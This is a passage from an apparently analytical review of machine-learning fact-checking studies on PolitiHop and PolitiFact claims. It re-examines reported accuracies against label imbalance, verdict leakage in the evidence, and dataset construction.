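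3. The model averages its predictions over the three most probable paths.

The justification comes from causal inference. Zhang and colleagues assume that a hidden factor, such as the habits of the people who made the data, influences both the text and the label. They want the effect of the text alone, which they write with the operator "do":

P(label | do(G)) = Σ P(r | G) × [Σ P(label | r, g) × P(g)]

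G is the claim with its article, and the outer sum runs over the possible paths r. The inner sum runs over articles g in general, so that the prediction depends on the path and not on other features of the particular article. The model approximates the inner sum using five typical training articles for each label.

This works only if the hidden factor does not affect the path. But the model learns which moves to make from the labels, so it could learn to move to the stock sentence. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the model's paths include that sentence.

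They tested the model on PolitiHop's 200 test claims, on the adversarial version from 2021, and on a new "Hard" version. For the Hard version, GPT-4 wrote a claim similar to the original and evidence that pointed to the opposite label for the new claim. This evidence then replaced the non-evidence sentences in the original article. The labels stay the same in all three versions, so always answering "false" gets 75.0% throughout. These are the accuracies from 2024:

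| Model | Original | Adversarial | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| BERT, all sentences together | 76.0 | 74.5 | 71.5 |
| Transformer-XH | 75.5 | 77.0 | 72.3 |
| Causal Walk | 80.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |

Unlike the 2021 BERT model, this one reads the sentences as a single text, so it can compare facts across them. It still gets only two more claims right than the always-false rule. The test was not quite fair to it, because it can read at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The articles average 569 words, according to *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*, so this model usually missed the end. The other models received at most 20 sentences per claim, from articles that average 28 sentences.

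Causal Walk labels eight more claims correctly than BERT, a difference of 4 percentage points. This is larger than any gap between BERT and Transformer-XH on the original test set in 2021, but it is small given that each score has a standard error of about 3 points. Transformer-XH had already reached 80.5% in 2021 with extra training on LIAR-PLUS.

The Hard set also gives a rough test of whether models relied on the stock sentence, since replacing the non-evidence sentences removes it wherever annotators had not marked it as evidence. BERT gets nine fewer claims right on this set, and Causal Walk gets two fewer. (Transformer-XH's score of 72.34% is impossible with 200 claims but matches 102 of the 141 claims in the development set.) GPT-4's misleading sentences could explain these drops by themselves, so the models probably did not depend much on the stock sentence.

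When Zhang and colleagues trained the model to follow the sentences that PolitiHop's annotators had selected, accuracy on the original test set fell from 80.0% to 78.0%, a difference of only four claims. They suggest that the model used too few paths because evidence sentences are so rare. Though the drop is small, there is no evidence here that learning the annotators' selections helps a model find the label.

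### The drop on balanced data

The most striking result in *Causal Walk* comes from a "Symmetric" test set. Zhang and colleagues kept only the true and false claims and paired each with a similar claim by GPT-4 that has the opposite label and its own evidence. In a harder version, the two claims share all their evidence. The table compares Causal Walk with three other models that pass information between sentences:

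| Model | Original true and false claims | Symmetric | Symmetric, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEAR | 89.5 | 51.2 | 50.9 |
| CICR-graph | 87.7 | 51.8 | 50.6 |
| CLEVER-graph | 86.5 | 52.0 | 53.2 |
| Causal Walk | 88.3 | 57.0 | 54.1 |

Label imbalance, rather than reliance on shortcuts in the text, could explain much of the models' fall from 87–89% to 51–57%. PolitiHop's test set has 149 false claims and 21 true ones, so always answering "false" would score 149/170, or about 88%, on the original claims. On the Symmetric set, where every claim has a partner with the opposite label, the same rule would score exactly 50%, a fall of 38 points. This calculation uses the published counts but does not appear in *Causal Walk*.

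The number of correct answers points the same way. The percentages fit 171 original claims, one more than the published counts, and 342 claims in the Symmetric set. GEAR gets 153 of the originals right and 175 of the Symmetric claims. If it labels the originals the same way both times, it gets only 22 of GPT-4's 171 claims right, and always answering "false" would get about 21. Causal Walk would get 44. (The table in *Causal Walk* labels the first column as adversarial, so a few answers on the originals may differ.)

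Causal Walk's 57.0% on the Symmetric set is 24 claims above chance, which is probably too many to be luck, so it can recognize some true claims. The other three models are barely above chance. They seem to have learned little more than that most claims are false, which is hard to detect with a test set that has so few true claims. But the drop is weak evidence of whether they skipped reasoning steps or relied on the stock sentence. A balanced test of real claims would separate these explanations better, and PolitiFact has published more than enough true verdicts to build one.

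### Conclusions already in the evidence

A model can also infer the label from the journalist's judgement. PolitiHop leaves out the closing summary, but journalists comment on a claim throughout an article. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested how much this helps. To create the Politi-Fact-Only dataset, three annotators went through the articles for 2,982 PolitiFact claims and deleted hints of the verdict and any analysis that came after the claim, including remarks that connect one fact with another.

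One article checks a claim that a photograph shows a crash in Eminence, Indiana. Shukla and colleagues give two examples of text to delete: a remark that people are mischaracterizing an old picture, and the words "but this photo doesn't show it". The article also states that a photographer took the picture in Fort Worth, Texas, in February 2021. That fact is enough to refute the claim, but once the other text is deleted, the model has to infer that the claim is false.

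The deletions shortened the articles by 18% on average, by 25% for false claims and by 10% for true ones. Journalists apparently comment more when they reject a claim, so the amount of commentary may be a clue to the label.

In July 2025, Shukla and colleagues reported that language models lost 22% in macro-F1 on average when they read the filtered articles. Their detailed results for three small models, with five possible labels, show a larger loss:

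| Model | Macro-F1, full article | Macro-F1, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The average fall here is about 26 points. The figure of 22 matches the average fall in micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each claim has one label. On the filtered articles, accuracy was 28% to 34%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common labels.

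Some of the drop in scores may be due to missing facts. Shukla and colleagues dropped 18 claims because too little evidence remained, and other articles may have lost useful information too. Larger models' scores also fell less when the models broke the claim into questions and answered them one at a time. With this method, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell only from 0.45 to 0.38.

The deleted connecting remarks matter most for PolitiHop. In the coronavirus example, a journalist had already compared the dates of the two posts with the start of the outbreak. Without that comparison, a model would have to compare the dates itself, and hop layers might then be useful. PolitiHop's articles may therefore make multi-hop reasoning look less necessary than it is, because the journalist has already done part of it. Filtering all 500 articles and repeating the comparison between Transformer-XH and BERT would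 test this. At the 20 to 25 minutes per article that Politi-Fact-Only took, the filtering would take about 190 hours.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (November 2025), instead supplied the conclusions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, released in 2024 and early 2025, on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims with six possible labels. Given only the claim and its speaker, standard models had a macro-F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Built-in reasoning helped little. The models that improved gained 0.06 on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than the standard Gemini 2.0 Flash. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but made Google's Gemini models worse.

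Summaries of PolitiFact articles helped far more consistently. DeVerna and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write them and gave each model the three, six or nine that best matched the claim. Macro-F1 rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. They conclude that the models' main limitation is a lack of the right information rather than an inability to reason over it.

The experiment cannot show this, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the top three 96% of the time, so a model could often score well by finding it and copying the label. Models with web search may also have been able to copy the verdict, since GPT-4o with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. PolitiHop is a better test of reasoning because it leaves out the verdict, although its articles still contain the commentary that Shukla and colleagues removed.

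### Extracting evidence without annotators

PolitiHop's small size limits every comparison made with it. In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) cite PolitiHop as an example of how costly manual annotation is, and describe an automatic alternative called PrimeFacts. They collected 13,106 PolitiFact articles published up to September 2025 and removed sentences that state the verdict. They treated sentences with links as evidence, since journalists usually link to a source when they present a fact. This yielded 49,718 links, just under four per article.

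They compared these sentences with two alternatives. In one, a language model rewrote each sentence so that it made sense alone, for instance by replacing "he" with a name. In the other, the model read the article and wrote its own list of facts, no longer than the list of linked sentences. In May 2026, they reported these macro-F1 scores for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B:

| Evidence | Two labels | Five labels |
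|---|---|---|
| None (most common label) | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Linked sentences | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Linked sentences, rewritten | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Facts chosen by the model | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The gain from rewriting suggests that connecting sentences is hard partly because it requires working out what they refer to, as with "both posts" in the coronavirus article. But the rewriting model had access to the claim and the whole article, so it may also have added facts from other sentences, doing some of the multi-hop reasoning before the test began.

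PrimeFacts could supply far more training data than PolitiHop, but it cannot replace PolitiHop's evidence sets. Sahitaj and colleagues acknowledge that their method lists facts separately and does not record how a journalist combines them. The method also misses evidence without a link. PolitiHop could help measure how much evidence is missed this way, because its release records which sentences contain links and which ones the annotators selected.

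### Newer systems and the datasets they use

*ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) each test a multi-hop system on Wikipedia claims, not on PolitiHop. Both use HoVer, whose claims require up to four Wikipedia articles, and EX-FEVER, whose claims require two or three steps between linked Wikipedia pages.

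HoVer and EX-FEVER have an advantage over PolitiHop because each claim comes with a known number of hops. In August 2026, ReflectFact, running on GPT-4o mini, had a macro-F1 of 83.3 on HoVer's two-hop claims, 76.9 on three-hop claims and 73.7 on four-hop claims. But the claims in both datasets were written to require multiple hops, so progress on them does not show that checking political claims requires the same skill.

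Earlier systems were tested on PolitiHop. *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification* (Si, Zhu and Zhou, 2023) reported 71.6% accuracy for a model built on Transformer-XH, using five sentences per claim. *Fact in Fragments* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported 74.1% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 57.7 for a system that uses GPT-3.5 to split a claim into simple facts and check them one by one.

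It is hard to tell how good that accuracy is, because it is unclear which claims it was measured on. The scores that Zheng and colleagues list for other models all match a whole number of correct answers out of 141 claims, which suggests that they come from the development set, where always answering "false" gets 69.5%. Their own score does not match a whole number of correct answers on either that set or the 200-claim test set. If it comes from the test set, it is slightly below the 75.0% that always answering "false" gets there. The macro-F1 is about twice what that rule achieves, so the system does recognize some true and half-true claims, but Transformer-XH had reached 57.3 on the test set and 64.6 on the development set in 2021. Zheng and colleagues tested the benefit of splitting claims only on HoVer, so their results do not show whether it helps with political claims.

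There appear to be no published results for the leading language models of late 2026, either on PolitiHop or on recent PolitiFact claims.
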